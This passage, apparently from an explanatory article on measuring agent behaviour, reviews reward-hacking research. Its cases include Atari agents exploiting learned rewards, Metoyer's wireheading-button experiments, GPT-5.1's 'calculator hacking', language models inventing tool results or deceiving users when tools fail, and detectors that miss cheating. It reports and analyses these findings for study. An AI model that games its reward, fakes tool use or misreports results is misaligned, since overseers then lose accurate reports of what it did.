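For evidence from more complex tasks, Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key and complete the level, after which the game ends and the agent can get no more reward. The trained agent climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there indefinitely. The learned reward function rewarded it for being on the top rung, presumably because people had preferred clips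 in which the agent was close to the key. This fits the theory well, but Marklund and colleagues are interpreting an earlier experiment. They didn't measure the degree of conflation in the game, and they think their definition is probably too restrictive to hold exactly in real settings.

Marklund and colleagues interpret the agent's behavior in a second game from the same study, Private Eye, in a similar way. The agent moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding and collected learned reward without scoring in the game. Sometimes it jumped towards the suspect and missed. They treat the misses as a separate fault, in which the agent seems to get learned reward for almost catching the suspect.

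## What happens when an agent can collect reward through an action nobody intended?

In Video Pinball, an Atari 2600 game, the player uses flippers to keep the ball from falling out at the bottom of the table. The player can also nudge the table, but too much nudging counts as a "tilt" and brings a penalty. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network that plays this game better than people do. The network ignored the flippers and played entirely by nudging, gently enough never to tilt the table.

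The agent first steered the ball through a pipe at the top right exactly four times. It then sent the ball repeatedly through a pipe at the top left. Every pass through either pipe scores points. The paper gives two explanations for why the agent stopped at four. A figure caption says that four passes activate a multiplier, while the supplement says that the fourth pass earns an extra ball and that the game gives no more extra balls until the player loses one. The supplement adds that passes through the left pipe also build up a bonus, which the game awards when the player loses the ball.

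Counting scoring passes would not distinguish this strategy from skilled use of the flippers. Counting flipper presses would be more useful, but the count probably wouldn't be zero, because the trained agent took a random action 10% of the time. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the strategy with heatmaps that show how much each pixel contributes to the network's choice of action. They argue that watching the agent play does not make it obvious that it ignores the flippers.

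Training rewarded a higher score, and nudging raised the score, so the agent was doing what it was trained to do. Nudging would probably have failed on a real pinball table, which tilts after a few strong movements. An unintended action can also ruin training when relying on it is a poor way to earn reward. Metoyer's two preprints of November 2026, the source of the DoorKey counts discussed earlier, are about this case.

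### A reward for relieving needs

In the first study, *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer gave each agent three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1. It starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step. The first need falls by 0.1 each time the agent sees a view that is new in that episode. The second drops to 0 when the agent picks something up, and the third drops to 0 when it changes a door's state.

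The agent's *drive* at step $t$ is the sum of the squared needs, and its *satiation reward* is the fall in the drive:

$$D_t=h_{\text{view}}^2+h_{\text{pick-up}}^2+h_{\text{door}}^2,\qquad r_t=D_t-D_{t+1}.$$

The drive starts at $3\times0.5^2=0.75$. Picking up the key then gives a reward of about 0.25. If the agent drops the key and picks it up again, it gets almost no reward, because the need has had no time to grow back. When needs grow without relief, the drive rises and the reward is negative. The agent can observe its needs, and it also gets the usual task reward, close to 1 for a quick solution.

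In some runs, Metoyer turned the otherwise idle "done" action into a button that sets all three needs to zero, which gives the agent a reward equal to its whole current drive. Pressing it is a form of *wireheading*, acting on the reward signal or its inputs instead of on the task.

Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, with discount factor $\gamma$, the satiation rewards add up to

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}=D_0-(1-\gamma)\bigl(D_1+\gamma D_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\bigr)-\gamma^{T-1}D_T.$$

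Both subtracted terms are zero or positive, so the total can't exceed the starting drive, 0.75. The proof still holds with the button, because zero is already a possible value for the needs. An agent that presses at the first step collects the full 0.75, and each later press only restores the reward the agent has lost since the previous press as its needs grew. Metoyer asked whether this ceiling protects the reward from exploitation, because other researchers have proposed bounded rewards as a safer target for training.

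The formula resembles potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With the potential $\Phi=-D$, the shaping reward would be $D_t-\gamma D_{t+1}$. If the potential were also set to zero at the end of the episode, the total shaping reward would be $D_0$ whatever the agent did, and pressing the button would only delay the goal.

The satiation reward leaves out the $\gamma$, and the needs can be above zero when the episode ends. These two differences produce the two subtracted terms. The first penalizes the agent for needs during the episode, and the second for needs left at the end. Both depend on what the agent does, so they can change which policy is best, and here they make pressing the button slightly worthwhile. Metoyer calculated the best policy on a simplified grid. Under that policy, the agent presses once if needs grow by 1/160 per step and twice if they grow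 by 1/40, then reaches the goal. The presses add only 0.012 and 0.048 points, respectively, to what the agent could get without the button.

### Solving the task still pays more

An agent that never reaches the goal gets no task reward, so it can earn at most 0.75 in an episode. If solving the task earns more than that, every optimal policy solves it. Metoyer checked this on 200 random DoorKey layouts by finding the shortest solution to each and adding up its rewards. Without any button presses, the lowest total was 1.42 at a growth rate of 1/160 and 1.19 at 1/40, the two rates used with the button. With one or two presses, the lowest total was about 1.46 or slightly higher at both rates.

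The check was less clear-cut at a growth rate of 1/20, which Metoyer used only without the button. On 35 of the 200 layouts, the shortest solution earned no more than the ceiling. Dropping the key and picking it up again once raised the reward above the ceiling on every layout, with a minimum of 0.97. So at this rate the best policy solves the task, but it may repeat a rewarded event on the way.

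Metoyer made these checks after the experiments. They also assume an agent that can see the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only part of it. So the checks don't establish the best policy for an agent with that limited view.

### With the button, almost no agent learned the task

All the agents learned with *PPO* (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. PPO compares the result of each action with the result it expected, and the difference is called the *advantage*. It can also *normalise* advantages, which means rescaling them within each small batch of experience so that they always have the same average and spread. Metoyer trained 20 agents from different random seeds in each setting, and used the same 20 seeds with and without the button:

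| Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without button | Solved with button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All | | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

An agent counts as having solved the task if it succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training. In KeyCorridor, the second task, all 20 agents solved the task without the button. None solved it with the button, although Metoyer had predicted that 6 would.

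The satiation reward helped when there was no button. With normalisation on, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey from the task reward alone. Adding the satiation reward (growth 1/160) raised this to 20, and adding the button as well lowered it to 1. Agents therefore did worse with a satiation reward they could fill themselves than with none. With normalisation off, no agent learned DoorKey from the task reward alone, so the button could not lower the result below that baseline.

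Metoyer also charged the agents for each press, with normalisation on and growth at 1/160:

| Price per press | Solved | Median episode length | Presses per episode (median) | Share of steps (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 | 38.6 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 | 27.1 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 | 0.36 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 | 0.00 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button, the agents again learned the task in every run, although more slowly than they did without a button. On the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing at a penalty of about 0.011, but Metoyer did not test any penalty between 0.01 and 0.1.

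When the penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.1, presses per episode fall by a factor of about 75, but presses per step fall by a factor of only about 4. Most of the drop in presses per episode comes from shorter episodes, because agents that reach the goal in 35 steps have little time to press.

### Farming that loses reward

Some agents without the button failed in a different way, by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key until time ran out. With normalisation on, this farming became more common as needs grew faster. No agent farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

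The farming agents at 1/20 favoured picking up and dropping, which made up 48–63% of their actions, compared with about 29% for a random agent. Yet farming lost them reward. Repeated pick-ups kept one need low while the other two stayed almost full, and the satiation rewards added up to between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. Metoyer later ran the same agents on the 200 layouts. The highest discounted total in 1,749 failed episodes was −0.54, far below what the agents could have earned by solving the task.

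Metoyer also tried a fixed bonus for each event, without a ceiling or normalisation. All 20 agents repeated the event to collect the bonus, making about 297 pick-ups and gaining 77 points per episode. With the satiation reward, agents also repeated the event, but they lost points by doing so. A high count of pick-ups therefore doesn't establish that the pick-ups gain points.

No agent was still farming in KeyCorridor at the end of training. But early on, the median agent peaked at between 8 and 28 pick-ups per episode, depending on the setting, compared with 6 for agents that got only the task reward. By the end, the medians were between 1.0 and 1.7. Someone who counted pick-ups only early in training would have expected the farming to last.

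### Nine predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments and later grouped them into 23 hypotheses. The results supported 14 and went against these nine:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| A single formula predicts how many agents farm | With a lower discount factor it predicted at most 2 of 10, but 7 farmed |
| Agents that are paid only once per event don't farm | The label "farmer" applied to all 10 |
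| Agents farm because they discover farming before the goal | Early starts in the goal room left 10 of 20 farming, against 9 without them |
| Farming rises with the size of the satiation reward, and normalisation removes this effect | With normalisation off, nobody farmed at any size |
| Needs that grow back speed up learning | Agents whose needs never grew solved the task slightly sooner |
| Normalisation increases heavy pressing | All 80 agents with a free button pressed more than five times per episode |
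| At a price of 0.1, agents keep pressing and fail | All 20 solved the task |
| Farming also occurs in KeyCorridor | No agent was farming at the end |
| At least 20% of the agents that found the goal and then lost it had partly learned the task | 7 of 77 had (9%) |

Two of these failures come from the counting rules. An agent counted as a "farmer" if it made more than five repeat pick-ups or door changes per episode. Replays showed that the agents rewarded once per event were dragging out their episodes, not repeating events for reward. Agents that have learned nothing can also cross this threshold if their episodes are long. Agents with only the task reward and no normalisation had a median of 5.7 pick-ups per episode, although they got no reward for pick-ups. The threshold for heavy pressing was just as easy to cross, so it could not reveal any effect of normalisation.

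### A reward found by search

A designer might try to find a reward without such weaknesses by automatic search. In the second study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer searched over rewards with four needs, for new views, pick-ups, drops and toggles (changes to a door, or opening a box). Each need had its own weight, relief and growth rate, so twelve numbers defined each reward. An evolutionary method called CMA-ES, which gradually concentrates on the region where earlier candidates did well, tried 120 candidates, and a random search tried another 120. Each candidate's score was how well agents learned DoorKey and a second task, UnlockPickup, when they trained with it.

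The reward selected from the evolutionary search has positive weights on all four needs, but only the need for new views grows back. One pick-up, one drop and one toggle each empty their need for the rest of the episode, so the agent can't profit by repeating them. In DoorKey, all 20 agents trained with this reward solved the task, compared with 8 of 20 that had only the task reward. It also helped on a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had never used. There, 4 of 20 agents solved the task, while none did with only the task reward. (The first study's satiation reward got all 20 to solve it. On this task it pays for new views, for picking up the key and for opening the locked door, but not for other pick-ups or doors.)

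The button was not available during the search. Metoyer predicted that adding it would make learning collapse, then trained new agents on DoorKey using the selected reward, with and without the free button. All 20 agents solved the task without the button, but only 4 of 20 did with it. The average success rate over training fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that other agents had reached from the task reward alone. The search had found a reward that agents couldn't farm by repeating pick-ups, drops or toggles, but it couldn't select against a weakness that never appeared during the search.

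### Is 39 presses a lot?

The table shows how the agents in the second study behaved. The figures for presses and randomness are from late in training, and the satiation reward is the average per episode:

| Measure | Without button | With button | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 (task reward only) |
| "Done" actions per episode | 0.0 | 39.4 | About 71 (random agent, 500 steps) |
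| Share of steps | 0.004% | 7.9% | 14.3% (random agent) |
| Satiation reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 | 0.640 (ceiling) |
| Policy entropy | 0.387 | 1.516 | 1.946 (random agent) |

The trained agents pressed the button roughly half as often as a random agent would, though their 39.4 presses per episode can look compulsive. Those presses took up only 7.9% of steps, which implies episodes of about 500 steps. A random agent would press about 71 times in 500 steps, and about 91 times in a full 640-step episode.

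Most of the presses also gave the agent almost no reward. A press at the start of an episode gives 0.64. After that, only the need for new views grows back, taking 258 steps to go from empty to full. Pressing every 12 or 13 steps gives at most a few thousandths of a point each time, and even that only recovers what the agent lost as the need grew. An agent pressing the button for reward would have little reason to press it more than once or twice.

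The 7.9% rate is high compared with that of agents without the button, which almost never took the "done" action late in training. But those agents had learned the task, and an agent that goes straight to the goal avoids every useless action. One setting of the first study shows that the rate is a poor guide to success. With growth at 1/160 and normalisation off, agents with the button pressed it on 9.6% of steps and none solved the task, whereas agents for whom the same action did nothing took it on 8.1% of steps and all 20 succeeded. The median counts per episode were 61 and 2.5, mainly because the successful agents finished much sooner.

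The label "tamperer" has the same problem. In the first study, Metoyer applied it to any agent that had the button and averaged at least one press per episode. All 80 agents in the four main DoorKey settings qualified, but so would the best policy, which presses once or twice and solves the task. The second study's label for behaviour resembling wireheading required both poor learning and more than one press per episode. Metoyer acknowledges that a random policy would also have pressed that often, and treats the loss of learning as the main evidence.

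Satiation reward doesn't clearly separate the two groups either. Without discounting, the total for an episode is the starting drive minus the final drive, so it depends only on how low the needs are at the end. The averages of 0.637 with the button and 0.592 without it are both close to the ceiling. The task reward does separate them, because an agent that reaches the goal quickly earns almost another point.

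*Policy entropy* is more informative. It measures how random the agent's choices are:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s),$$

averaged over the states that the agent visits. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, $H$ is 0. If it chooses uniformly among seven actions, $H$ is $\ln 7\approx1.946$. An entropy of 1.516 is what an agent would have if it chose evenly among about four and a half actions, while 0.387 corresponds to about one and a half. In the first study, the median entropies with the button were between 1.84 and 1.94, very close to random.

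The two agents in the first study that solved DoorKey despite the free button each had the lowest entropy in their setting, at 1.16 and 1.32. The first also had the highest press rate of the 20 agents in its setting (6.7% of steps), while the second had the lowest in its own (21.7%). Low entropy doesn't prove that an agent has learned the task, since an agent that makes the same mistake every time would also have low entropy. An agent can also succeed without very low entropy. The agents that took the useless "done" action on 8.1% of steps all solved the task, with a median entropy of 1.14.

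### Pursuit of the button, or failure to learn?

These results could mean that the agents learned to pursue the button and gave up the task, or that they never learned the task and pressed the button often because they were doing a bit of everything.

Several findings from the first study support pursuit. With normalisation on, after 200,000 training steps, the agents pressed on a median of 25% of steps at the slower growth rate and 71% at the faster one, both well above chance. At the faster rate, they still pressed more than chance at the end of training, on 27% of steps with normalisation and 19% without. A policy can favour one action this much and still be nearly random. An agent that presses on 27% of steps and chooses evenly among the other six actions has an entropy of 1.89.

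The agents also kept their needs low. When Metoyer replayed them, their drive averaged between 0.018 and 0.043 over an episode, compared with 0.75 at the start. But random pressing would also keep needs low, because it resets them every seven steps on average. Metoyer did not measure a random agent, but the reward formula gives an estimate of its average drive. At a growth rate of 1/160, it would be about 0.015, no higher than that of the trained agents. At 1/40, it would be roughly 0.10–0.15, compared with 0.023–0.043 for the trained agents. So there is good evidence that agents learned to use the button when needs grew fast, but much weaker evidence that they did when needs grew slowly.

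The order of events suggests that most of the agents that failed never learned the task. The typical agent with the button first reached the goal after about 27,000 of its two million steps, and only one of the 80 never reached it. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 ever succeeded in at least 10% of recent episodes and then fell to half their best rate or less. In 6 of these 7, button pressing rose clearly above chance before success declined, as one would expect if the button drew them away from the task. In the seventh, pressing never rose that far. Of the other 70 agents, 68 never reached a 10% success rate, and the remaining two kept more than half of their best rate.

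Pressing the button can also prevent learning by removing the rewards that would have led the agent to the goal. At the start of an episode, the agent earns about 0.25 for picking up the key. If it pressed the button 16 steps earlier and needs grow by 1/160 per step, it earns only 0.01 for the same pick-up. With the reward found by search, a single press removes all reward for pick-ups, drops and toggles until the next episode. An agent that presses at random is then left with little guidance except the rare reward for reaching the goal.

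This would explain why the button was so harmful with normalisation off, since no agent learned DoorKey from the task reward alone in that setting. It can't be the whole explanation with normalisation on, because 11 of 20 agents then learned from the task reward alone, but only 1 of 20 learned with the button. Metoyer suggests that frequent small rewards from the button set the scale when PPO normalises a batch and so drown out the occasional reward for reaching the goal, but neither study tests this.

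The penalty experiment fits both readings. At 0.1 per press, an agent that presses 91 times loses about 9 points, so training with PPO strongly discourages pressing, whether the agent is pursuing the button or pressing it by chance. Once the agent stops, the key and the door give reward again. To separate the two readings, one could disable the button for some agents and reset their needs at the times when another agent pressed its button. If these agents also failed, the lost rewards for the key and the door would be enough to explain the failure. Neither study includes such a control.

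On balance, the evidence better supports a failure to learn the task, with some learned use of the button when needs grow fast. Metoyer summarizes the first study in similar terms, writing that PPO fails to learn the task, that the policy stays diffuse, and that the press rate adjusts to how fast needs grow. This summary is more cautious than the study's subtitle, which uses the word "wireheading."

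### One author, small grids and one algorithm

Metoyer is the sole author of both studies, so they are not independent replications of each other. Both use small MiniGrid tasks, and Metoyer reports their weaknesses in unusual detail. In the first study, Metoyer self-reported when the predictions were recorded. For the second, Metoyer published the plan for the search and the final tests in a public repository before the search began, but tested the button only in DoorKey and with only one of the rewards that the search found.

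The results may also depend on PPO's settings, which were nearly the same throughout. These included a small bonus for high entropy, to keep the agents exploring. When other rewards give an agent little reason to prefer one action, such a bonus can help keep its policy close to random. Metoyer did not vary the size of the bonus, so it is unknown whether agents with a smaller one would have learned the task, settled on the button or done neither.

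## What do counts of tool calls and reasoning words show about language models?

A language model acts by writing text, so testers count patterns in that text, such as search requests or the word "wait". A program can count these patterns in millions of transcripts. But a model can request a search it does not need or ignore the results, and it can write "wait" without checking anything.

### How a language model calls a tool

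A model calls a tool by writing its request between special tags. In *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one pair of tags sends the enclosed text to a web search and another sends it to a Python interpreter. A program outside the model detects the tags, runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model continues writing from there. The call count is the same whether the model uses the result, misreads it or ignores it.

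Training often rewards only the final answer, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Yang and colleagues used a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model attempts each question several times. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the attempts at that question. Training makes everything the model wrote in an above-average attempt more likely, including its tool calls.

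Suppose the model tries a question eight times and searches in four of the attempts. Three of the attempts with a search are correct, but only one without a search is. Correct attempts then have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1, so attempts with a search average 0.5 and those without average −0.5, and training will make searching more likely. If two attempts in each group had been correct, both averages would be zero. A reward based only on the answer therefore favours useful calls but does little to remove calls that neither help nor harm the answer.

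### Paying for the call itself

Designers sometimes use reward shaping to get a model to call tools at all, by adding a bonus for the call.

Suppose the model already answers correctly with probability $p$, and it gets a bonus $b$ for making at least one call. Its average reward is $p$ without a call, and $p+b$ if it writes its answer and then makes a pointless call. Giving the bonus only for correct answers doesn't help much, since the average reward with a call is then $p(1+b)$, still more than $p$. The ToolsRL paper (April 2026) reports that rewarding tool use led to redundant calls, often after the model had already written its answer. A reader can tell that such a call came too late to help from a log that keeps the order of events, but not from a total count of calls.

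### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, a commercial model that OpenAI released in November 2025, learned a similar habit. It sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaved as if it had searched the web. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this *calculator hacking* and classify it as a form of reward hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

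A count of browser calls would have overstated how much research GPT-5.1 did, because a calculation typed into the browser counts as a call just as a real search does. To tell them apart, a detector has to read the model's input to the browser and its later reply to the user. Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-5 Thinking, as the detector and gave it the reasoning that GPT-5.1 wrote before answering.

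OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in its comparison of GPT-5 models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an overall rate of deceptive behaviour of 7.7% of production traffic for GPT-5.1, compared with 1.6% for its successor, GPT-5.2. These totals also include invented facts, false claims about tools and overconfident answers, so calculator hacking accounts for only part of the 7.7%.

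Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found the behaviour before release, though they established this only in retrospect. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) later replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 through GPT-5.1. The behaviour appeared at a similar rate as in actual use, so it did not depend on anything specific to people's requests in late 2025.

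OpenAI added calculator hacking to the behaviours it tracks in new models, but the behaviour persisted. Williams and colleagues measured 11.0 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4, far above the 1.7 they had forecast for GPT-5.4. These rates correspond to about 22 cases in a sample of roughly 200,000 conversations and about 250 in a sample of roughly 700,000, so the rise is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

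The published rates are calculated over all turns, including those in which the model never opened the browser, so they don't show whether the rise came from GPT-5.4 misusing the browser more readily or just opening it more often.

An event's name can also suggest a motive that nobody has measured. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists what appears to be the same behaviour under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". But a model could use the browser for arithmetic because it had learned to avoid citations or because it had learned to make web calls for reward, and each cause would need a different fix.

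A model can also make the opposite mistake by reporting results that no tool returned. Williams and colleagues count cases in which a model misstates a tool's output or invents a result. The rate rose from 65.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 206.8 for GPT-5.4, nearly six times GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking. In these cases, a count based on the model's own reports about its tools would be too high.

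Breaking a tool is one way to separate calling it from using its output. OpenAI asked models questions that require browsing but made every browser call return an error. An honest model should then say that it couldn't find the answer. GPT-5.1 was deceptive in 9.4% of these tests and GPT-5.2 in 9.1%, although the deception rate in production traffic had fallen by about four-fifths.

### Planting a false reason to search

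OpenAI's case shows that rewarding tool calls can go wrong in a real product, but outsiders can't rerun GPT-5.1's training without the bug. Yang and colleagues studied a different cause of useless calls in a controlled experiment, where they rewarded only correct answers and put a misleading cue in the questions.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where Python can help. In each training run they added one cue to every question of one type. In three runs, they added a cue that suggested searching to the factual questions. The three cues were a line imitating a source label from a web index, the tag "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents.

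During training, a model that searches when a question is factual and a model that searches when it sees the cue behave identically, because every factual question has the cue and no maths problem does. They make the same number of searches and earn the same reward, like the two agents that find a key that is always in the same corner. Yang and colleagues separated the two by adding the cue to maths problems. They asked each test problem with and without it and calculated

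$$\Delta=\text{search rate with cue}-\text{search rate without cue}.$$

Since the problem is otherwise the same, its difficulty and subject can't explain the difference. The tests used problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the model had not trained on:

| Cue | Test set | Search rate with cue | Without cue | Difference in points |
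|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 19.9 |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 39.2 |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 7.7 |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 20.1 |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 21.7 |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.5 |

Before training, none of these cues changed the search rate by more than 0.4 points. The model therefore learned the association during training, which lasted only 30 steps.

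A tester who used only ordinary maths problems would have missed the cue's effect on searching. On DeepMath problems without a cue, the model trained with answer tags searched 1.7% of the time, slightly less than the 2.4% for a model trained without any cue. Accuracy was also an unreliable sign of extra searching. When the web-index label raised searches on GSM8K by 39.2 points, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, from 84.4% to 83.0%. The answer tags caused far fewer searches but lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

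### Why Python calls hardly rose

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, to the maths problems in training and then to factual questions in testing. Python calls hardly rose. On factual questions from the same source as the training questions, the notebook header lowered the rate by 0.3 points and a "code" tag raised it by 0.7. The largest change, 5.2 points, came from a line that normally opens a Python script. But the same line raised Python calls by 4.1 points in a model trained without cues, so training on the cue added only about one point.

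Yang and colleagues explain the contrast by *task competence*, the idea that a model comes to associate a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use the tool well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on maths stayed between about 45% and 50%. The model made little successful use of Python, so it had little basis for associating a cue with that tool.

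The programming cues might also have been weaker, so Yang and colleagues swapped the cues to check. Programming cues on factual questions raised useless searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points, a much smaller effect than that of cues whose meaning fits the tool. Search cues on maths problems produced no clear rise in Python calls. The cue's meaning therefore matters, but a suggestive cue had no clear effect when the model had not learned the tool well.

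The evidence that competence explains the difference is weaker than it looks from the number of runs, because in every run the model learned to use search well and Python poorly. Some other difference between the tools could be responsible. For instance, if the model solved maths problems about as well without Python, calling it would have earned little extra reward, so training would not have linked its use to anything. A run in which the model learned to use Python well would test this directly. Yang and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, from a single random seed.

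The same limit applies to their finding about imperfect cues. They varied the share of questions with the answer-tag cue that belonged with search, and measured useless searches on DeepMath:

| Share of cued questions paired with search | Rise in searches, in points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

Yang and colleagues suggest a threshold between 70% and 80%. The same break appears on GSM8K, but those results come from the same six trained models, so they aren't an independent replication. With one model on each side of the gap, the drop could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

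### Charging for unnecessary calls

To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary. Their "tool-necessity reward" subtracts 0.5 points for each unnecessary call and adds nothing for a necessary one, so two unnecessary calls cancel the reward for a correct answer. They chose a penalty because a bonus could have encouraged unnecessary calls.

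Useless searches almost vanished when the cue was present, with a search rate on maths problems of between 0.0% and 0.3% in all six tests. Accuracy on maths was roughly the same as, or higher than, that of models trained without cues.

Yang and colleagues report results for the penalised models only on maths problems, where the right number of searches is about zero. A model that never searched at all would have the same search rates, so these results don't show that the model still searched when it should. Checking that would require its search rate and accuracy on factual questions.

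A simple calculation shows how a penalty could make a model avoid a useful tool. Suppose a call raises the chance of a correct answer from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and the judge labels calls of this kind unnecessary with probability $q$. With a penalty of 0.5, calling pays only if

$$p_1-p_0>0.5\,q.$$

If the model gets a calculation right 80% of the time without Python and 95% of the time with it, the gain from using Python is 0.15. Calling Python then lowers the expected reward if the judge objects to more than 30% of such calls. In that case, training would push the model towards answering without Python, where it makes four times as many mistakes.

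This is a practical concern because the judge's instructions define a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without the tool, and they list double-checking as unnecessary. If the judge follows them, $q$ is close to 1 for a call that checks an answer. Such a call would have to raise the chance of success by about 50 percentage points to be worth making. The penalty therefore discourages the model from checking its answers, which many users would want it to do.

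The judge can also be too lenient. It receives the question, the tool's name and the tool's input, but not the result or the rest of the transcript. On a factual question that requires a search, it could approve a search made after the model had written its answer, or one the model had already made four times. The penalty targets calls to the wrong kind of tool and is less suited to the late calls that the ToolsRL paper describes.

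### When call counts are informative

The search rates in Yang and colleagues' experiment are informative because the researchers knew that search was of little use for the maths problems and measured a baseline on the same problems without the cue. The increase from 0.9% without the cue to 40.1% with it is therefore strong evidence that the cue drives the calls. We could infer very little from a 40.1% search rate on a mixed set of questions.

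A count of zero is also informative, as it was for door openings. If a model made no searches, its answer can't be based on a search, even if the answer mentions one. The number of calls also matters in itself when estimating what an agent costs to run, because calls are part of that cost.

A low count of tool calls is harder to interpret, because an agent may make few calls if it plans each one carefully or if it gives up early. The share of successful calls can be high in both cases. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (October 2025) found that agents that made fewer calls used their tools more successfully, which is a reason not to treat frequent calls as a sign of skill. But cutting an agent's calls won't necessarily make it more skilful. Suppose one agent makes a single call per question and 90% of its calls succeed, while another makes four and 60% succeed. The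 second averages 2.4 successful calls per question against 0.9, and it may need the additional successful calls to answer a hard question.

### Counting "wait"

Testers also count phrases that sound like self-correction, such as "wait" or "let me check". Interest in these phrases grew in early 2025, when DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. As training went on, the model wrote longer reasoning and reconsidered its steps more often. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" in which the model interrupted itself with "wait" and started again.

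*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, already wrote such passages. Reinforcement learning therefore can't have introduced them, although it may have made them more frequent or more useful.

One test of whether self-reflection was useful compared R1-Zero's answers to the same questions with and without it. In nearly half of the comparisons, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate, which is close to what one would expect if self-reflection words carried no information about whether an answer was right.

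Comparing answers to the same question matters here, because models tend to hesitate more over hard questions. Imagine equal numbers of easy and hard questions, with these results:

| | Share of answers with "wait" | Accuracy with "wait" | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| Hard questions | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| All questions | 45% | 46% | 79% |

Pooling the answers reverses the comparison, as it did with the near and far keys, and would wrongly suggest that hesitation does harm.

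Liu and colleagues also identified a reason for answers to grow longer that is unrelated to better reasoning. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution to training by the answer's length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each word carries a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-word answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-word answer. Because the penalty per word shrinks with length, wrong answers tend to get longer. The number of times the model writes "wait" per answer then rises, even if its rate per thousand words stays constant. Dividing the count by the answer's length removes this effect, but it doesn't show whether writing "wait" leads to a correction.

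Researchers have also changed the words directly. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) added "Wait" whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%. This is evidence that prompting a model to continue can help, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is two more correct answers. The gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than the word itself.

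Wang and colleagues (2025) did the opposite in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* They prevented models from writing "wait", "hmm" and similar words. In five families of models, reasoning became 27–51% shorter, and the paper reports no meaningful loss of performance. The two results are compatible because longer reasoning may help a model on some problems and be wasted on many others, and a model can check a step without writing "wait". A detector that searches for "wait" would record no self-correction in these models, however often they corrected themselves.

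## How far can counts of cheating be trusted?

A model can cheat without a detector registering it, just as it can correct itself without writing "wait". Missed cheating matters more, because developers use low counts of misconduct as evidence that a model is safe to release. They usually report a *hack rate*, the share of games, runs or answers in which a detector registers reward hacking. Hack rates for the same model can differ widely and all be correct. The simplest reason is that they count different things.

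### Games, runs and episodes

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of cheating in any one game, and a run consists of 20 games. If the games are independent, the chance that a run contains at least one game with cheating is

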